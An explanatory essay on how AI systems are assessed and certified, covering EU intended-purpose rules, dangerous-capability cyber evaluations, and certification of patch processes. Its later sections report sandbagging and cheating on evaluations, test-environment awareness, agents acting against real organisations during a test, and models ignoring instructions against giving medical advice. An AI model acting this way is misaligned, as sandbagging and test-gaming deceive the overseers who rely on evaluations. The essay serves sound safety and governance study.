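The July 2026 amendment added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. An EU security certificate can support a claim of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, so a provider may be able to use one certificate for both laws.

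The two laws define intended purpose in almost the same words, but the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) adds the term "reasonably foreseeable use", meaning use that need not match the manufacturer's stated purpose but is likely to result from foreseeable human behaviour, technical operations or interactions. Manufacturers have to consider both this use and the intended purpose when they assess security risks. Foreseeable departures from the stated purpose count as misuse under the AI Act, while the Cyber Resilience Act treats some of them as further uses that the manufacturer has to plan for. The Cyber Resilience Act's wording suits general-purpose products better, since most of what people do with a chatbot is neither a purpose the provider named nor a misuse. But that law concerns cybersecurity, so its broader wording does not make manufacturers responsible for what a chatbot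 helps its users write.

### When someone changes the purpose

A system's purpose can change after the provider sells it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, but a customer's employee does so anyway. Article 25 of the AI Act places the provider's duties on anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The employer might therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which one lawyer calls a "massive time bomb".

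In principle, this rule and the Commission's draft guidelines would together leave few gaps in responsibility. Microsoft is responsible if it promotes Copilot for recruitment or fails to exclude that use consistently. Otherwise, a customer that adopts Copilot for recruitment is responsible. In practice, many employers will not know what their staff type into a chatbot, and few could carry out the assessment even if they knew.

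The July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which gives providers a reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing. A customer that ignores the exclusion then has all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. That may deter a careful company, but it will do little about one that has not noticed the change.

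Suppliers have firmer obligations to a provider that sets out to build a high-risk system. The two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, even if the supplier offers a general-purpose model under an open-source licence. The travel company could use such an agreement to require notice before the supplier changes the model behind the ranking tool.

### An emotion recognition system assessed for one use

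In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out an assessment of this kind on a small emotion-recognition system. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation that records a visitor's face with a webcam and changes a film according to whether the visitor looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised. They used a catalogue of questions about six dimensions of trustworthiness, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, and examined two of the six, reliability and fairness. They did not have time to examine the other dimensions that also carried a medium risk.

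They first rebuilt the original system, which was no longer under development, and found two serious problems. The training images had no information about age, sex or race, so nobody could measure fairness. The model was also barely more confident than random guessing. Its average confidence was about 27%, compared with 25% for a random guess among four emotions. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The documentation gave only the accuracy, which concealed the low confidence.

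They then added images, labelled them by demographic group and trained a larger model.

| Measure | First model | Improved model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model exceeded the required accuracy of 60%, and the team concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. Accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points, which the team considered acceptable. However, the model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 68%.

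The model was only 45.6% accurate for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger groups. Autischer and colleagues let it pass anyway, because they could not find more training images and older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that a provider would have to solve this problem before certifying the model for other settings. Their decision is reasonable for an art installation but would be unreasonable for a care home. A certificate of this kind therefore depends heavily on the stated use, and a provider can easily choose a use that makes a weakness irrelevant.

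The exercise had no legal force. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the team did not carry out the Act's conformity procedure, which also requires a quality management system, monitoring after release and a formal declaration. The team also assessed its own work, whereas a provider would have needed a notified body, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics and the harmonised standards were unfinished. Since February 2025, EU law has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, whatever an assessment finds.

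The system was also an easy case because its input is always an image from one camera and its output is one of four words. The team could therefore measure nearly everything it does, which would be impossible for a product that accepts any text a user types.

### Medical advice from general chatbots

Regulators of medical devices have long relied on intended use. In the United States, software marketed for diagnosing or treating patients is generally a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A general chatbot that gives the same medical advice may not be a medical device if its maker does not offer it for that purpose.

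Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how much this distinction matters in practice. They gave two popular language models a range of clinical scenarios to see whether the models would provide decision support like that of a regulated device, which the FDA had not authorised any language model to do. Both were easily prompted to do so. According to Penn LDI, the research institute where Weissman is a senior fellow, the models did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. American law exempts some decision support from device rules if clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves, which they may not have time to do in an emergency.

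The experiment shows that two models could be led to give device-like advice, but it did not measure how often doctors rely on such advice. The argument about purpose does not depend on that frequency, because the instruction to avoid device-like advice was in effect a statement of intended use, and it did not reliably limit the models' output.

Models have also become less likely to warn their users. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers containing a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images. A disclaimer does not limit what a model can do, but it at least reminds patients what the product is not for.

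EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, ranked chatbot misuse first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In May, Martin and Peile (2026) called ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, an unregulated medical device and urged the FDA to intervene. They relied on the existing test of intended use, arguing that the service's intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. Much of the dispute under American law, as under the Commission's guidelines, is therefore about who decides what a product is for and on what evidence.

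Such a product would still be hard to assess under device rules. Liu (2025) points out that its broad functions and non-deterministic output strain the FDA's existing approach, which follows a device through its life cycle.

### Whether a stated purpose narrows the product

None of these rules removes any of a model's abilities. Even if the travel company describes its ranking tool as a recruitment product in all its published documents, the model inside can still write malicious software.

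Supporters can reply that the rules give the company reasons to narrow the tool. Every foreseeable misuse is another risk the company has to assess and may have to answer for. It can avoid many of these risks by replacing the text box with a form for uploading applications and showing recruiters only a rank. It also has to monitor the tool after release. If the logs show managers using it to select people for dismissal, the company can no longer call that use unforeseeable and has to prevent or assess it. This reply is convincing for a company that knows its customers and sells a product for one purpose, if users can't get around the restrictions.

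The case for liability is less convincing for the developer of the underlying model. Wang and colleagues explain that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, and that the law is reluctant to blame the makers of general tools with many lawful uses. For example, people don't sue a telephone company when criminals plan a robbery by phone. The supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. After another company has fine-tuned a model, a court may find it hard to separate the component from the product. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, because there are few developers and they keep control over the systems they release.

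The AI Act's high-risk rules also do not apply to most products. The booking assistant is not a high-risk system, so its provider has no duty under these rules to assess whether customers will use it to write fraudulent letters, however foreseeable that is. The Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

The EU has already gone beyond intended purpose for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, the July 2026 amendment bans the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems intended for this. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly be made to do it without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. The provider of a general image generator therefore needs working safeguards,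 whatever the generator's stated purpose. Wang and colleagues had proposed mandatory filters for much the same case four months before the EU adopted the rule.

Such rules are still unusual. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. Prohibitions there cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Schwab and colleagues also identify an inherent limit of assessing a single application. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and they carry over to every system built on it, so an assessor who examines only a recruitment tool, for example, may never see them.

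## The case for evaluating capabilities instead of declared functions

An assessor can also look for dangerous capabilities in the model itself, before anyone builds a recruitment tool or a booking assistant on it. Supporters of capability-based evaluation ask what a system can do, whatever its developer says it is for. Since nobody can list all of the model's functions, they need a list of harms and a way to find out whether the model could help cause each one.

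Hacking is a good example of why evaluators disregard declared functions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly arises as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer building a better coding assistant may therefore also make it better at cyberattacks, and its product documents would describe only the coding functions.

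### From a harm to a decision

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify foreseeable misuses, work out which could be catastrophic, test adversarially for dangerous capabilities, set limits on the risk they will tolerate, and use all of this when deciding whether to go ahead. Break-ins at companies are a convenient example for following these steps in detail.

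Evaluators start with a harm that is specific enough to test. "Cyber misuse" is too vague, so they might choose a case in which somebody with little skill uses a model to break into a well-protected company network and steal its research. They then ask what the model would have to be able to do. An unskilled attacker cannot correct the model's mistakes, so the model would have to find weaknesses, combine them over many steps and recover from its own failures. A skilled attacker might need help with only one of these steps, so evaluators worried about skilled attackers have to look for a more modest capability.

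Evaluators next build tasks that require the capability. They cannot attack a real company, so they use puzzles, deliberately vulnerable programs or simulated networks called cyber ranges. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They revise their instructions, give the model tools, let it work for a long time and run it repeatedly. They may also train it further on similar tasks. They usually want a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be capable of it.

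Finally, they compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI calls its highest cybersecurity threshold "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No test score defines this threshold, so somebody has to judge which scores would indicate it. Before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, but said that early results were strong enough that it could not rule it out. It therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. That is the sensible way to assign the burden of proof, since a developer who waited for proof of danger might find it only after release.

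The developer should decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches the threshold, or it will be tempted to move the threshold for a promising model. Barrett and colleagues quote advice from the American standards institute, NIST, that where there are catastrophic risks, development and deployment should safely stop until someone can manage them. Each dangerous capability also needs its own threshold. Similarly, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight dimensions side by side because a single average could hide poor safety behind strong general performance.

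### The argument from inability

If a model stays below the threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe with respect to that harm because it is not capable enough to contribute to it. In November 2024 AISI published a template for an argument of this kind about cyberattacks. It was meant to form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. In general terms, the argument has four premises:

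1. The harm requires the model to have a certain capability.
2. A model with that capability would succeed at the test tasks.
3. The evaluators brought out the model's abilities at least as well as anyone who will have access to it could.
4. The model failed so consistently that chance does not explain the result.

If all four are true, nobody can use the model to cause the harm. This conclusion does not depend on the model's intended purpose, on cooperative users or on refusals that always work. It holds for an agent that acts on its own initiative and even for a thief who copies the model's parameters. The shared text interface is also no longer a problem, because the model has no dangerous capability to separate from the useful ones.

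The argument has two limits that better testing will not remove. First, it covers only the harms on the list, so evaluators have replaced a list of functions with a list of harms that may also be incomplete. The list of harms is more dependable because it is shorter and outsiders can write it without knowing the product, whereas a vendor writes its own Security Target. But evaluators will not test for a harm that nobody has thought of. Second, the argument is useless for harms that take little ability. Any current model can write a convincing fraudulent letter, so a developer cannot claim that its model is unable to.

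### Duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union requires tests of this kind for the most capable models. Besides its rules for high-risk systems, the AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that carry "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues object that training compute is a poor guide to harm, but the Act uses it mainly to determine which models must be examined.

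The duties that Article 55 places on the providers of these models don't depend on an intended purpose. Providers have to evaluate the models with up-to-date, standardised methods, including adversarial testing. They also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act leaves the choice of tests open. Much of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies may sign. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then determines which tier the model has reached, allows a safety margin and decides whether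 the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to reduce the risk or hold the model back.

The chapter also covers elicitation. Evaluators have to limit the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, for example by varying its tools, prompts and computing budget or by fine-tuning it, and they should match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve. They also have to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. The company describes the results in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. This is not certification, because no laboratory issues a verdict on the model. A company that does not sign the Code can comply by other adequate means.

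Developers do most of the testing themselves. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one they have already assessed or they search for evaluators and cannot find any. Government institutes also provide outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, which the research organisation METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

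Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries outside the EU and found none that legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A provider that evaluates a model carelessly now risks a penalty and not just criticism. The value of the testing power depends on the Commission's technical staff. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*,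 published less than four weeks before the powers took effect, the Commission promised to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, which suggests that the capacity was not yet sufficient.

### Two models in a hardened network

AISI's 2026 tests show how quickly a safety argument based on a model's inability can fail. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

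AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers gave it stronger protections and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems without human help, starting with network access but no login details.

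On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved Zero Energy. The figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
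| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. The range had automatic protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders, one Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to work their way towards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened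 organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also noted that the range may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

The test fits fairly well with the half of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" that covers attacking hardened targets given only a general goal. It is debatable whether a network without defenders counts as hardened, but nobody could now use this range to argue that either model can't carry out such an attack.

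GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are harder to interpret. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with the newer GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones, compared with 63%, 30% and 39% for GPT-6 Astra. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the highest tier. An evaluator who relied only on Zero Energy would therefore have recorded a complete failure for a model that could solve about one in six of Irregular's hard challenges.

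Evaluators can also infer little about a model from a conclusion about its predecessor. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, task length would grow roughly sixfold in a year instead of threefold, and later models exceeded even that trend. Evaluators who test once a year could therefore miss most of the progression from a harmless model to a dangerous one.

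### What sixty failures prove

If a model fails all sixty of its attempts at a range, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds in fewer than about 5% of attempts, by the same calculation as for the booking assistant's refusals.

But an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 5%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost $168, as a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra did, all 100 would cost $16,800. Sixty failures therefore don't rule out that a model would almost certainly work for a criminal willing to pay for 100 attempts.

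To show that even 100 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluators would have to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to about 0.05%. That takes about 5,800 consecutive failures, which at the same price would cost nearly $1 million for a single task.

Small samples can also understate a model's capability. Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts had a 34% chance of seeing no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, so its success rate in that setting is probably above 78%, but not necessarily 100%.

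These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If a faulty tool stops the model at the same point every time, evaluators learn little more from 60 attempts than from one. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder, though an attacker can spread 100 attempts over 100 companies. Evaluators can also learn from how a model fails. A model that regularly reaches step 30 of 32 is close to succeeding, while one that never gets past step 2 probably isn't, even if both score zero. A good argument from inability therefore needs the records of the attempts as well as the count.

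### Getting the best out of a model

Critics can most easily attack the premise about elicitation, because somebody may always find a better way to use a model. The effect can be large. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the test's maker, ARC Prize, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This ability is harmless, but if it had been dangerous and the threshold had been 90%, evaluators using the standard setup would have placed the model well below the threshold.

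More computing time can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing time changes its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Further training can also change what a model can do. Some developers of open biological models remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never acquires dangerous abilities. In October 2026 AISI judged this effective for protein models, but found that the effect might not last if somebody fine-tunes them. An evaluator who tested such a model only with prompts might have concluded that it could never acquire those abilities.

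Safety concerns put a practical limit on how far evaluators can go. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events across ten runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that it resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This was prudent, but a criminal would not do the same, so the safest test does not bring out the most ability.

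Defenders of the method can answer that evaluators only have to outdo the people who will have access to the model, within the time and money those people are likely to spend, and then leave a margin. The Common Criteria limit an evaluation in much the same way by stating how strong an attacker a product should withstand. Evaluators should therefore report each result with the tools, number of tokens and amount of further training the model was given. This answer works well for a model that fails by a wide margin, but it is weak for one just below the threshold, because a difference like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would be enough to put that model above it.

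### Tests and real tasks

Raza and colleagues' first principle is validity, meaning that a test must measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Cyber tests often fail to do this. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, in which every model did almost perfectly at finding a flaw that the testers had planted. That result alone would have led people to greatly overestimate the models, because all nine leading models scored zero when the testers used a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library.

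The importance of such a mismatch depends on what the evaluators want to prove. To show that a model is dangerous, they need a task at least as hard as the real one, so the missing defenders in Zero Energy weaken the case against the Astra models. The task must be no harder than the real one if they want to show that a model is incapable. A model that cannot exploit a planted flaw in a small program is unlikely to find a hidden one in a large program, so a fairly easy, artificial test can support an argument from inability.

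This helps less as models improve. Once a model passes the easy tests, evaluators need harder ones, which may require something that a real attack does not. Real networks have forgotten computers and careless staff, but AISI deliberately left such weaknesses out of Zero Energy. A model that failed that test might still have broken into an ordinary firm. If the five months of work on Zero Energy is typical, the tests also take longer to build than they remain useful.

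### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may work out that it is being tested, a possibility that an evaluator of routers can ignore. In an experiment in April 2026, AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and took precautions to conceal who ran it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

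Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The company fears that a model could then "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. It might do so because a person instructed it to, or on its own initiative, for instance to improve its chances of release or to escape closer monitoring. Sandbagging would directly defeat the argument from inability, because evaluators would mistake unwillingness for inability.

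Models can also make themselves look more capable than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in the test software instead of solving the task, the evaluators may credit it with an ability it lacks. They can usually detect this by reading the records, but deliberate failure is harder to detect because it may look exactly like genuine failure.

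Evaluators have some ways to counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They can make tests more realistic, look for unexplained differences between similar tasks, or train a model on correct solutions and check whether it improves more than so little training could explain. AISI has compared ten detection methods in an exercise in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Sandbagging is not a concern when a model passes a test of a dangerous capability without cheating, because a model cannot fake having broken into a network. Capability tests are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety, and this difference grows as models become better at deceiving.

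### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the research organisation that ran the pilot with four developers, also reviews the risk reports Anthropic publishes about its own models. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. In the second version, METR anticipated changes to the report, which suggests that an outside reviewer can get a developer to revise its case.

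METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

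METR therefore reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, largely by arguing that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe. That argument holds only while models remain this limited, and Anthropic released more capable ones in November. If the next models can cause a catastrophe, the argument will no longer hold, and METR did not find the other evidence strong enough to replace it.

The review can fairly be read as a success for capability-based evaluation, since an outsider with access to confidential material corrected the public account. But this also means that readers of the public report alone could not have judged how good the monitoring was. Buyers of certified products are in a similar position, because they don't normally see the laboratory's technical report.

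### Above the threshold

If a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, its developer has to argue that people will not be able to use the capability, or that the model will not use it unprompted, because more testing cannot restore the argument that the model lacks it. This requires evidence about safeguards, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra, testing its safeguards harder in response to the possibility of a "Critical" model.

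Removing the capability is seldom attractive, because defenders want it too. A company looking for vulnerabilities in its own network needs a model that is good at finding them, and the European Commission's action plan promises a scheme for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity work. If the capability stays, someone has to decide who may use it and for what, so intended use, which capability-based evaluation had set aside, becomes relevant again.

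The two arguments need different tests. AISI's December results do not measure how well OpenAI's public safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off. A perfect record of refusals would not have shown what the models could do in Zero Energy. Evidence about safeguards also applies to only one deployment. A model that lacks a capability will lack it on any computer, unless further training or better tools add it. But a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the model without its safeguards, so a developer who relies on safeguards also has to show that nobody can steal the parameters.

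Developers who publish their models' parameters have even fewer safeguards, because they cannot operate filters or close accounts when the models run on other people's computers. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

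## The case for certifying the developer's processes

A capability test, like a product certificate, applies only to the version tested. AI developers release new models every few months, and change the instructions, filters and tools around them even more often. Some people therefore think assessors should certify the developer instead, by checking how it builds, tests and repairs its products and whether it follows its own rules. Certifiers of ordinary IT products have struggled with a milder form of the same problem.

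### Patching or staying certified

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the router's encryption software, and the vendor publishes a patch within a week. The certificate covers only the old version. As Patel points out, every operator then has to choose between installing the patch and running an uncertified version, or keeping the certified version with its known vulnerability.

Installing the patch is usually the better choice, but it also carries a risk. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 9569, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), warns that a vendor can introduce a new defect in the fix or while distributing it. No independent evaluator has checked for such defects, so users have to assess the risk themselves. Those who keep the certified version should protect against the known flaw in another way, such as by blocking outside access to the vulnerable function.

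Schemes can extend a certificate to a changed product through a process called assurance continuity. If the scheme accepts that the change has not weakened the earlier assurance, the product needs only "maintenance". Otherwise a laboratory has to re-evaluate it, reusing earlier results where it can. A new colour for the router's menus would probably need only maintenance, while a new encryption library would probably need re-evaluation.

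Patel considers certificate maintenance too slow, because it moves at the certification scheme's pace while patches have to keep up with attackers. Some organisations therefore run patched versions that the certificate doesn't cover, and others run certified versions that attackers know how to break into. According to ISO/IEC, vendors mostly avoid re-certifying updated versions, mainly because of the cost and delay. In 2023 neither the Common Criteria nor its evaluation methodology, the CEM, had dedicated methods for evaluating only the changes to a product.

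Attacks improve even if a product stays the same, so certificates need an expiry date, after which someone must evaluate the product again. But expiry dates don't keep certification current for a product that changes every month, because the certified version is obsolete long before a five-year certificate expires.

### Evaluating the patching process in advance

TS 9569 addresses the delay by adding patch management requirements to the first evaluation, so that evaluators examine how a vendor makes patches before any exist. The vendor has to document how it monitors the product for flaws and how it develops and releases fixes. Each patch's effect on the product's security is then assessed in a security relevance report.

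The product also needs a "loader", the function that installs patches, and evaluators examine it like any other security function. Under the specification, a patch must take effect completely or not at all and must change the product's version identification. The product must also remain secure if something interrupts the installation. For the router, evaluators could give the loader a patch with a forged signature, cut the power halfway through an installation and check which version the router reports afterwards.

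The evaluators do not test the later patches. ISO/IEC says that the patched product is "not necessarily evaluated", and that assurance about it comes from the earlier examination of the process. That assurance gives the router's owner some reason to install a patch before the re-evaluation is finished. Each scheme still decides whether to change its own rules, because the specification only lists options. The method is at an early stage of use. The 2026 programme of the ICCC included a talk by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the laboratory secuvera on their experience with it, including its "surprises".

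### Model updates and cloud services

The specification allows a patch to replace the whole product, so a new AI model could formally count as a patch, but the method works best for small changes. An engineer who corrects a few lines of the router's software can usually work out which functions the correction affects, whereas a developer who retrains a model cannot tell from the new parameters which old test results still hold. The developer would have little to put in the security relevance report until somebody had tested the new model.

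Patel notes that customers of cloud services have no evaluated configuration to set up, because the vendor runs the only deployment and changes it continuously. When releases are weekly or daily, an evaluation that takes months certifies a version that nobody uses any more. Customers usually cannot refuse an update, so the vendor chooses between patching and staying certified for all of them.

One response is to check a service continuously. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cloud services that collects data at frequent intervals, compares it with a reference and reports deviations. The system also starts a process to correct deviations and notifies the certifier of serious ones. For instance, it could check every five minutes whether a service uses TLS 1.2 or later. The certificate stays valid as long as all the results are acceptable. When the paper appeared,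 the components existed only in preliminary versions, and the planned pilots had not yet validated them.

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, applies the same idea to AI. The organisation being assessed first turns each requirement into measurements with thresholds. Software then takes these measurements throughout the system's life and updates its conformity status. In one example, the software monitors an assistant for customer-support tickets for leaks of personal data.

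Continuous checks can detect that a product has changed for the worse, but only in ways that somebody has chosen to measure. Software can check a TLS version by comparing its number with the minimum allowed. It is harder to measure whether an AI assistant helps fraudsters, and repeating the test every five minutes does not make it easier.

### Certifying the pipeline or a stable core

If a product is released as a series of versions, a certifier has to decide what the certificate should cover. Patel discusses two options and thinks neither is developed enough yet for a certification scheme to use.

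The certifier could certify the process that produces the versions and evaluate only a sample of the versions themselves. Suppose the travel company releases a new version of its booking assistant every week. A laboratory would examine how the company reviews changes, which tests it runs and who can approve a release. It would also pick four of the year's 52 releases at random and evaluate them thoroughly. The buyer would no longer be assured that anybody had examined the version in use. If three of the 52 releases contained a serious flaw, the laboratory would have a 78% chance of picking none of those three.

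Alternatively, the certifier could cover only a small core that rarely changes and let the rest change freely. The gateway between the assistant and the booking database is a good candidate, since the company can replace the model every month without changing the gateway. The buyer still gets a tested product, but the certificate doesn't cover the model, which writes all the answers that customers read. The core also has to change when the company adds functions. If the assistant starts booking hire cars, for example, the gateway needs new rules and the laboratory has to test it again.

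The travel company could combine the two, with a product certificate for the gateway and a process certificate for how the company chooses and tests models. Vendors can make either approach easier. Patel advises them to design products so that patches affect the evaluated functions as little as possible, and to state which kinds of update preserve the certified configuration. He also recommends a command that lets an administrator check whether the product is in that configuration. A cloud service could similarly report which model and gateway are handling requests.

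### Standards for AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It covers the organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to direct its work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have its managers review the results. An outside body can then certify the management system.

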